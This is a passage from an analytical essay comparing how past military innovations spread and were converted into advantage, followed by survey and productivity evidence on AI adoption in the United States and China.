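Aircraft carriers were expensive too, but organization mattered more. A carrier navy has to train pilots and deck crews, practise launching many aircraft at once, and give senior commands to people who aren't gunnery officers. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. The United States and Japan had carriers by 1922, and by the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, both were ahead of Britain in using them. One reason is that Britain put its naval aircraft under the air force in 1918 and did not fully return them to the navy until 1939. Britain lost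 its lead despite starting four years earlier, as can happen when a follower has a shorter conversion time. Later followers found it much harder. The Soviet Union, which could afford a vast submarine fleet, did not complete a carrier for conventional jets until about 1990.

Horowitz treats nuclear weapons as expensive but less disruptive, since an air force could deliver the first ones with bombers and crews much like those it already had. His theory therefore predicts that wealth and industry will decide who gets them. This fits the first four nuclear powers reasonably well, but the theory is better at identifying which states could adopt a weapon than which will want it. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being poor, while Germany and Japan are rich but rely on an American guarantee instead.

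Organizational flexibility is also hard to measure before the result is known. Horowitz uses an organization's age as one indicator, on the view that older organizations are more rigid. Critics of his chapter on suicide terrorism, writing for the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF, thought size was a better measure. If historians can choose between age and size after they know who adopted the innovation, the theory becomes much easier to confirm. Aircraft carriers are a stronger case because the obstacle, separate control of ships and aircraft, was visible years before the war.

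### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

The battleships Horowitz studied spread quickly among countries that could afford them. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the most advanced weapons no longer spread this way. Copying once saved followers time and money, they argue, but weapons have since become too complex for it to help much. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 needed 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

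A country copying a stolen design needs laboratories, machine tools and experienced workers good enough to use it. The Soviet Union obtained information on how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its own milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The country also needs knowledge that nobody has written down. Engineers learn through testing which shortcuts are safe and which tiny errors cause failure, and this knowledge is spread across thousands of them. Three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin a stealth aircraft's protection against radar. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its own nuclear warheads because the staff who knew the process had left.

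The Gillis test this with two rising powers. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in December 1906, carried only big guns, was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Although Germany had barely more than a decade of experience in building warships and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design, it commissioned its first dreadnought in October 1909. The Gillis think it had matched the technology within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting their targets. Germany still did not gain control of the sea, because Britain had the shipyards and the money to keep a larger fleet. Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships at Jutland and Germany had 16.

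China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter took much longer. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data that included designs of American stealth aircraft, and China had obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. The J-20 still entered service with features that made it easier to detect and with weak engines, even though China had spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 project took about 20 years, as long as the F-22 had taken, so copying saved almost no time. The Gillis estimate that it cut costs by 14 to 20 percent, but their figures of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

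Comparing only two cases a century apart leaves room for other explanations. Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), pointed out that Dreadnought recombined existing technology, and suggested precision-guided weapons as a closer parallel to stealth. He added that export controls and intellectual property law also slow China down, so complexity may not fully explain the delay. In their reply, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis emphasized how little error modern aircraft tolerate, noting that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

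The two followers also began from very different positions. Germany in 1906 had an economy about as large as Britain's and some of the best steelmakers and chemists in the world, while China in the 1990s was still building aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The Gillis regard China as the easier test of the conventional view, partly because its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by only 88 percent between 1890 and 1916. But only a country that starts out poor can grow as much as China did.

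Since the article appeared, China has also fitted J-20s with better Chinese-made engines, and by most outside estimates it now has more J-20s than the United States ever had operational F-22s. A lag of 12 years in first service, and longer in quality, is still good evidence that copying isn't quick, but it doesn't show that the lead is permanent. A rival may also be able to counter a weapon without copying it. Interviewing the Gillis in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) raised the example of China's anti-ship missiles, which cost at most a little over $1 million each, while the newest American carrier cost more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that China has built carriers and fighters too, which it would be unlikely to do if missiles were enough.

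AI models are more like Dreadnought than the F-22 in how quickly rivals can copy them. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that new AI techniques spread in weeks or months through published papers and downloadable models, while the skill of adapting a model to a particular military task stays inside the organization that learned it. A rival could then have an equivalent model within months and still need years to build an aircraft that uses it. The Gillis doubted in 2019 that AI could replace the judgement of experienced designers, but they also blamed software for most of the delays in advanced weapons. AI that writes and checks software well could shorten those delays for both leader and follower, though both would still have to test engines and fly prototypes.

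### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country able to build one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, so it turned its lead into a military advantage over Japan almost immediately. But Japan was close to defeat and could do little to stop a lone bomber. The United States needed a much larger force against the Soviet Union, a continental power with a huge army, and it built that force slowly.

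*The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, describes the early American nuclear force. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. By 1949 it had about 170. Crews stored the early bombs in pieces, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them, all from one base in New Mexico.

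In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army would still be able to overrun much of western Europe. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, so its allies would have lost territory in an atomic war.

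Stalin seems to have understood these limits. During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city going. A few Americans wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but President Truman did not. The American bomb did not make Stalin accept American terms. It may have discouraged him from going further, but this is impossible to prove.

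The United States had a larger advantage in usable nuclear weapons after its monopoly ended than during it. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, and Soviet bombers could not threaten American cities on any scale until later in the decade. But American planners now had to consider what a few Soviet bombs could do to London or Paris. The Soviet Union had also built its first bomb sooner than American intelligence expected, partly because it copied a design that spies had supplied. Theft helped the Soviet Union more than it helped China with the J-20 fighter, although the Soviet Union still had to build an entire industry to produce the plutonium.

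### Precision strike, 1972–91

American forces had a longer and much more useful lead in precision strike, which means finding a target and hitting it with a guided weapon, often from far away. In May 1972, American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived repeated raids since 1965. The laser-guided bomb was then a better version of an old weapon. To change how wars were fought, the armed forces also needed radars that could follow vehicles far behind the front, computers to pass on their positions and aircraft that could get past air defences.

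The Pentagon developed guided weapons and stealth aircraft in the 1970s and 1980s to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army in Europe. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, explains that better technology spared the United States from having to match the Soviet military tank for tank. The Assault Breaker program, begun in 1978, aimed to combine airborne radar with missiles that could destroy tank formations before they reached the front, and the F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that such conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The Soviet Union had guided weapons too, but its electronics industry was too weak to supply the rest of the system, much as Russia's electrical industry had been in 1914.

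The United States first used most of these elements together on a large scale against Iraq in January 1991, 19 years after Thanh Hoa. Six weeks of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting drove one of the world's largest armies out of Kuwait, and about 150 Americans died in battle. Guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the munitions American forces dropped, according to a 1997 review by Congress's audit office, though they did a large share of the damage to difficult targets.

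Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) questions how much technology can explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines with older tanks also suffered very few losses, and Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post guards in front of their positions. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons made such mistakes disastrous but would have achieved much less against a skilled army. The war is therefore good evidence that a technological lead can bring dominance over a poorly trained opponent, but weaker evidence that it can do so against an equally skilled one.

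China's response took about two decades. China studied the war closely, according to an article published by Air University, a US Air Force institution, and in 1993 it adopted a new military strategy for fighting high-technology wars near its borders. By 2010 American commanders judged that its DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit ships at sea, was ready for use. In 2015 Russia fired long-range cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea at targets in Syria. CNAS says that the United States had "decisive conventional overmatch" against regional adversaries for more than two decades after the Cold War. Harvard's Belfer Center (2021) wrote that the United States could no longer deploy its forces at will.

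Even at its peak, the lead did not allow the United States to disarm Russia or China, both of which had nuclear weapons, and it did not enable American forces to govern Iraq after 2003.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, the lead runs from the date the leader first had the capability to the date a rival had something comparable. Conversion time runs until the leader had a force that could change the outcome of a major war. Both dates often depend on judgement, especially for precision strike, because other countries had some guided bombs well before 2010.

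| Case | Length of lead | Leader's conversion time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military electrification, Britain over Russia | About 20 years, judged by electricity output per person | About 40 years, from the 1870s to 1914 | Russia's communications failed in 1914 |
| Dreadnoughts, Britain over Germany | 3 years, 1906–09 | About 8 years to build a large fleet | Germany matched the ships but not the numbers |
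| Carriers, Britain over the United States and Japan | 4 years, 1918–22 | Longer than its rivals' roughly 20 years | The inventor fell behind |
| Atomic bomb, United States over the Soviet Union | 4 years, 1945–49 | More than 4 years | No dominance |
| Precision strike, United States over China | Nearly 40 years, 1972–2010 | 19 years, 1972–91 | Dominance over regional powers only |
| Stealth fighters, United States over China | 12 years, 2005–17 | Unknown, since the two air forces have not fought | China's first version was inferior |

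Precision strike is the only case that clearly passes the strict test of converting a lead before the rival has the capability. It passed because the lead lasted for decades. Even the shortest lead in the table is several times as long as the present AI gap of six to nine months. A lead of months could still decide a conflict if AI made conversion far quicker than in any of these cases.

The sample is also biased, because historians write about innovations that became famous. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that doesn't mention electricity. Such lists favor single weapons with a clear date of entry into service, which makes conversion look quicker and simpler than it is for a technology with hundreds of uses. They also favor weapons that succeeded, so they exaggerate the value of a lead.

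Failures to turn a new technology into military advantage are easier to forget than successes. France had an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, when it went to war with Prussia in 1870. The army had kept the gun so secret that few soldiers knew how to use it, and commanders often placed it with the artillery, too far back to be effective. France lost the war within months. The mitrailleuse doesn't fit easily in a table like this one because its conversion has no end date.

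## Data on AI adoption in the United States and China

Neither country has finished turning AI into output, so nobody can yet measure how long this takes in either one. Surveys and usage data can only show how far each country has come, and their results differ on which is ahead. By Microsoft's estimates, Americans are about twice as likely as Chinese people to use AI. IBM found large Chinese companies more likely than American ones to have adopted it, and McKinsey found almost no difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each organization counted different groups and different activities.

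### How many people use AI

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code, at least once during the period. Someone who used a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 |
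|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% |

The American share reached 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured lags in the use of older technologies, and their method works here too. In early 2026 China was still well below the level the United States had reached in the first half of 2025, so it was at least ten months behind in use. That is somewhat longer than the six-to-nine-month lag between the two countries' best models.

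Microsoft's data covers China much less completely than the United States, though. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with data from more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. Many Chinese people use AI on their phones, through apps such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and Windows computers don't record that use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China. China's rise of 0.1 percentage points in early 2026 was the smallest of any economy on Microsoft's list, and uncounted phone use is a likelier explanation than a sudden loss of interest.

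China's official count of AI users is far higher than Microsoft's estimate. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts Microsoft's share for about the same time into 150.4 million users. Surveys also give higher figures than Microsoft's for the United States. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's figure.

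The 515 million Chinese users are equal in number to about 53 percent of the country's working-age population. Some were children or pensioners, so the real share of working-age people was lower, and the state body behind the figure may be inclined to report success. Still, on these surveys China's adoption rate is perhaps five or ten percentage points below the American rate, not half of it.

China has many more users than the United States under either method. CSIS puts the totals at 150.4 million in China and 57.9 million in the United States. Totals matter to a company that wants customers or data, but they are weak evidence of how well a country turns AI capability into economic or military power. A country of 1.4 billion people has more users of almost everything, and AI can speed up its economic growth only by changing a large share of its work.

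Even a perfect count of AI users would be a poor measure of a country's power. The United Arab Emirates leads the ranking at 70.1 percent, and France, at 47.8 percent, is far ahead of the United States, which ranked 21st in early 2026. Microsoft observed that the United States had fallen to 24th in late 2025 even though it led the world in both AI models and infrastructure.

### What counts as using AI at work

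In a survey of people in business that the consultancy McKinsey published in March 2025, 57 percent of respondents in North America and 56 percent in Greater China said they used AI themselves. CSIS adds that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China used it regularly for work, compared with 15 percent in North America, while 31 percent in Greater China used it for both work and personal purposes, compared with 42 percent in North America.

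The two regions appear to have been practically level in their use of AI at work. The Chinese figures of 25 and 31 percent add up to 56, and the North American figures of 15 and 42 percent add up to 57, which suggests that the 25 and 15 percent are people who used AI *only* for work. The 31 and 42 percent used it for both purposes, so they also count as users at work. *The Economist*, in a 2025 article that Mint republished, cites McKinsey for the claim that 19 percent of Chinese people and 12 percent of North Americans use AI at work. Those figures probably come from the same work-only category in an earlier edition of the survey. McKinsey's sample was also small for comparing regions, with 1,491 respondents across 101 countries.

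IBM asked about companies rather than people. It found that 50 percent of Chinese companies used AI, compared with a third of American ones, according to the article in Mint. IBM surveyed IT professionals at organizations with more than 1,000 employees in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The survey covered every kind of AI, so a manufacturer that used cameras to spot faulty parts could count as an AI user even if none of its employees had ever used a chatbot. Microsoft would have counted none of those employees.

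The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey includes the small firms that IBM left out. It draws on about 1.2 million businesses with employees, and the Bureau asks them whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 the question was about using AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent.

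Few of those extra firms can have adopted AI in the weeks between the two versions of the question. The new wording counts firms that the old wording left out, such as a plumber who used a chatbot to write advertisements. The Bureau also gives a plumber's business the same weight as Walmart, so the share of Americans whose employer uses AI is considerably higher than 18 percent.

| Survey | Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | United States | China |
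|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 | Any generative AI product during the quarter | Early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI, by their own account | August 2025 | 54.6% | – |
| China Internet Network Information Center | Whole population | Generative AI, by their own account | June 2025 | – | 36.5% |
| McKinsey | People in business | Use at work, if the categories don't overlap | Published March 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
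| IBM | Companies with over 1,000 employees | Any kind of AI in use | November 2023 | About 33% | 50% |
| US Census Bureau | Firms with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | Late 2025 | About 18% | – |

Much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent for the United States and IBM's 50 percent for China comes from the choice of firms and the wording of the questions, since IBM's own figure for large American companies is nearly twice the Bureau's. IBM's direct comparison of the two countries still puts China ahead. It is the best evidence in the table for a Chinese lead, but it is also the oldest.

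### Cloud computing and business software

A firm usually needs records that software can read to get more from AI than a chatbot in a browser. For example, an AI system can't chase unpaid invoices that exist only on paper. Firms that rent their accounting or sales software over the internet have a further advantage, because the supplier can add AI to the program they already use without a new installation.

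American firms are better prepared in this respect. They use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese firms, according to a November 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, as summarized by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. A 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries ranked the United States 17th and China in the bottom half. The essay also puts the American market for business software at about ten times the size of China's. Mint gives the same ratio and quotes Chi Ping Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describing the Chinese market as "not really that vibrant".

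China's lower prices and smaller economy explain part of the tenfold gap. *The Economist* notes that a dollar buys much more AI in China, where cloud companies have been in a price war and most models are free to download. But America's economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, so American firms still spend around six times as much on business software for each dollar of output. Chinese firms also write more of their own software and have long used unlicensed copies, neither of which appears in sales figures.

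Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's model had no software system to collect and process the necessary data, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval. Many rural hospitals still keep patient records on paper, and electronic records elsewhere are often incomplete or follow different standards. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, and hospitals have built AI into those systems to suggest treatments, predict risks and simplify billing.

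China might be able to skip this stage. It went from cash to phone payments without most people ever owning a credit card, and electric factories spread fastest where owners had no old plant to scrap. If AI becomes good enough to write a hospital's record system cheaply, not already having one will matter less. But hospitals would still have to organize decades of paper records and agree on a standard. The software gap is therefore good evidence that America has an advantage now, but weaker evidence that it will still have one in the 2030s.

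### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding argued before the current AI boom that China was worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he used 2020 data from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that ranks countries on dozens of indicators each year. He separated the indicators of innovation from those of adoption and found that China ranked 14th in the world for innovation but 47th for adoption. He called this gap a diffusion deficit.

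Mint lists five explanations: weak links between universities and industry, little openness to foreign expertise, a slow political system, aversion to risk and weakened market incentives. Most are long-standing features of how China works, so someone who accepts them would expect AI to spread slowly there too.

The deficit has since shrunk. In 2025, *The Economist* reported that China ranked 32nd for diffusion in WIPO's latest figures, up 15 places. The two ranks are comparable only if they use the same indicators. Even then, a country's rank can rise because others fail to improve, and at 32nd China's diffusion would still lag well behind its innovation.

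The data are also only loosely related to AI. They cover technology of all kinds, and ChatGPT did not exist in 2020. Since then, electric cars, phone payments and delivery robots have spread widely and quickly in China. A country can be slow to adopt technology on average but fast in the industries its government and consumers care about, so a national average does not reliably predict the adoption of any single technology. Ding's ranking is most useful as a warning against inferring adoption from patents and scientific papers.

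### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a plan to speed up AI adoption in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for 70 percent "penetration" of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

An essay in *Foreign Policy*, also summarized by Minval, notes that the meaning of these percentages is unclear. They could refer to people, firms or devices. If they refer to devices, China may get most of the way to the target just by people replacing their phones, because new phones increasingly come with an AI assistant. If they refer to people who regularly hand work to an agent, the target is extremely ambitious, because only 36.5 percent of the population used any generative AI in mid-2025, even by the official count. Officials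 who have to report progress will probably prefer the easier definition.

The most impressive figure cited as evidence that AI Plus is delivering results comes from IDC, a market-research firm, which estimated that almost half of Chinese industrial firms had adopted specialized models or agents by mid-2025. AI Plus didn't exist yet, so it can't have caused that adoption. The estimate also doesn't show how much each firm used AI. The essay that cites the estimate describes a company in Guangdong that trained a model on images from its cameras to improve quality control, and saves more than $140,000 a year. A survey would count this company as an adopter just as it would count one that had automated its entire production line.

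In January 2026 the Chinese government added goals for industry to meet by 2027: 1,000 industrial agents, 500 kinds of application and 1,000 model enterprises to demonstrate them. China has roughly half a million larger industrial firms, so the model enterprises would be about 0.2 percent of them. The government can meet all three goals without any change in national productivity. Any real effect will come from other firms copying the examples.

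Early reports of AI adoption can overstate it. After DeepSeek released a strong, free model in early 2025, news organizations reported that Chinese state companies, hospitals and local governments were adopting it quickly. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval, analysts who looked again some months later found the adoption slow, limited and superficial. Many institutions had bought a computer with the model already installed and had not connected it to the rest of their software. By one estimate in Mint, the state accounted for about half the demand for DeepSeek's model, so much of that demand came from organizations with political reasons to be seen using it.

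The *Foreign Affairs* essay also argues that central planning slows diffusion. It warns that local officials may move resources from proven uses, such as health care, to vague priorities, such as global cooperation, and that favoured state companies may keep bad products going. The second worry is more convincing than the first, since the plan also covers health care. The essay's best example also weakens its general case against planning. American doctors adopted electronic records largely because the federal government, under a 2009 law, paid them and their hospitals more than $30 billion to do so. A government can spread a technology widely if it pays for something specific, as this scheme did by requiring doctors to show that they were using the records.

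### Does China deploy while America invents?

Many commentators think China is ahead of the United States in using AI. Asia Times writes that "America is building AI; China is deploying it." Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that China "is running a different kind of race".

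Chan's remark describes China's aim, which is easier to establish than its success. The usual evidence for the broader claim is a contrast in spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest investors, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. But a data centre that trains a model can also run it for customers, so much of the American spending goes toward deployment.

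Everyday uses of AI better support the case for China. DT Next's *Smart supremacy*, written by a Shanghai-based contributor, describes a nursery school that uses facial recognition to pick out a child's photos for the parents, trains that accept a face as a ticket, and driverless taxis. Most of this is not generative AI, so Microsoft's figures exclude it, and China could well be ahead in such uses. *The Economist* says Chinese consumers take to AI easily because chatbots are mostly free, people trust the technology more, and companies worry less about lawsuits over privacy and copyright. Ipsos, a polling firm, found that 81 percent of Chinese respondents knew which types of product use AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans, though this awareness does not show that AI is raising economic output.

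A Chinese lead would matter most in manufacturing. According to *The Economist*'s analysis in Mint, 43 percent of China's venture capital for AI went into manufacturing in the previous year, against 3 percent in the United States. But Pearls and Irritations' *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems* puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's. If the percentages apply to those totals, about $3 billion went to manufacturing in the United States and $4 billion in China. Venture capital also excludes spending by established manufacturers and the Chinese state, which is probably much larger. China already installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined, so its factories have more machines for AI to control.

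The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that China does not lead in adoption. It bases this on cloud services, software, and links between universities and companies. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with co-authors from both a university and a company as Chinese researchers did. In 2023–24, 150 American universities and 38 Chinese ones had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. China produces more doctorates in science and engineering, about 50,000 in 2022 against 34,000 in the United States, but the essay contends that Chinese graduates' training is less suited to what employers need.

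These figures are less persuasive than the ones on software. The joint papers predate the current generation of AI, and having one conference author is a very rough measure of how well a university trains the ordinary engineers Ding considers so important. A student can learn to install and maintain an AI system from someone who has never spoken at a conference. The essay's evidence on hospitals is stronger, because it explains what stopped them from using a model they already had.

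Some accounts also count the popularity of Chinese models abroad in China's favor. According to the *Foreign Policy* essay in Minval, seven of the nine most popular models in mid-September on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. This is evidence about whose models developers choose, but an American firm that builds a product on a Chinese model raises American output. The figure is therefore relevant to the contest to supply the world with AI, which Kahl and Mitre count separately.

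### Which measures bear on national output

How much AI raises national output depends on the share of work it changes and how much more the workers or machines doing that work produce. A useful measure would record how many hours of work involve AI, in which industries, and whether firms have reorganized around it. None of the surveys does all of this for both countries. The Census Bureau's question comes closer than Microsoft's because it is about business, but it would be more informative if the Bureau weighted firms by employment and asked how heavily they used AI.

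Forecasts and preparedness scores are even weaker evidence. Mint reports that the IMF's index of readiness for AI puts America 20 percent above China, and that Goldman Sachs expects 40 percent of American firms and 30 percent of Chinese ones to have adopted AI by 2030. These estimates reflect judgements about the same institutions and infrastructure that are already in dispute, so they are not an independent check.

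Counting tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write, shows how intensively people use AI, which counting users doesn't. China's National Data Administration reported that the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of June 2025. Google said in July that it was processing more than 980 trillion a month, so Google alone had about the same daily rate as China, although its users are all over the world. But a token used for a joke counts the same as one used for a turbine design, and automatic summaries of search results add to the total whether or not anyone reads them.

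The right measure of adoption also depends on whether the concern is economic or military power. Manufacturing is about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, so AI in factories would do more for Chinese output, while AI in offices and software firms would do more for American output. Factories also matter more for producing ships, missiles and drones. America's advantage is best documented in cloud services and business software, which mostly affect offices. China may have an advantage in factories, but IDC's estimate has no American counterpart.

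None of the recent figures that cover both countries shows China converting faster than the United States, let alone fast enough to make up for its lag in models. Microsoft's figures suggest the United States is converting faster, and McKinsey's show no difference. China could still have a decisive lead in conversion inside its factories, but detecting it would require data on what they produce, such as output per worker or the share of faulty parts, which a count of firms that have installed a model doesn't measure.

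## Studies of how AI use becomes output

A firm whose employees work faster with AI doesn't necessarily produce more. Someone has to check the extra work, customers have to want it, and it has to earn more than the AI cost. Economists can follow these steps best in software, because programmers took up AI early and their tools keep a dated record of every change to a program.

### From writing code to releasing software

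Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging them into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound.

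By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, grew by a factor of 2.31. Because some of that growth might have happened without AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12 percent of that gain came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up over months of use.

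Even 1.46 may be too high. The simplest version of the comparison gives an average gain of 42 percent, but more cautious methods give 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues reply that the cautious methods wrongly assume much of the growth in early 2026 would have happened anyway. They may be right, but the size of the effect is far less certain than the doubling suggests.

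The extra code piled up at review. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not detect code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

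The company took ten months to double its output, far less than the decades factories needed for electricity but longer than the six to nine months between the best American and Chinese models. A Chinese rival would therefore have had models as good as the ones the company started with before the company reached its target. Gains were 44 percent in newer code, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 percent in code from before 2022. Old software may be an obstacle to AI much as old mills were to electric motors.

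Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. Programmers may adopt AI just as they start a busy project, so the matching also accounted for each developer's activity in the previous 12 weeks. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version for users.

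| Stage | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that the next stage needs. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. It is zero for left and right shoes, and infinite for two brands of identical nails. Suppose that code (X) and human effort (H) start out equally important to a stage's output (Y). An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

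Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1 and H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises output by 26 percent, and unlimited code would add practically nothing more.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might well stay flat even if the new apps were good. The figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, which probably matters more to national output.

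In *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues found an even wider gap between AI use and output. They trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had increased code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Much of their data predates agents that work alone, which is probably part of why the effect they found is much smaller than Demirer's.

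### From more output to more profit

Profit is a rough sign of whether the extra work was valuable. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent had moved beyond trials and were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of all respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, which Tinkoff and colleagues call "essentially unchanged". The 2025 figure was 39 percent, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*.

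The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 40 percent covers only large companies and the 37 percent covers companies of all sizes. Smaller companies made up almost two-thirds of the sample, and their use of agents did not grow. If every large company that began scaling agents had also begun to see a profit from AI, the share of all companies seeing one would have risen by only about five percentage points. The survey also could not detect an increase in a company's existing profit from AI, since a company whose profit had doubled would have answered yes both times. Still, a rise of five points should have been visible, and the share fell slightly instead.

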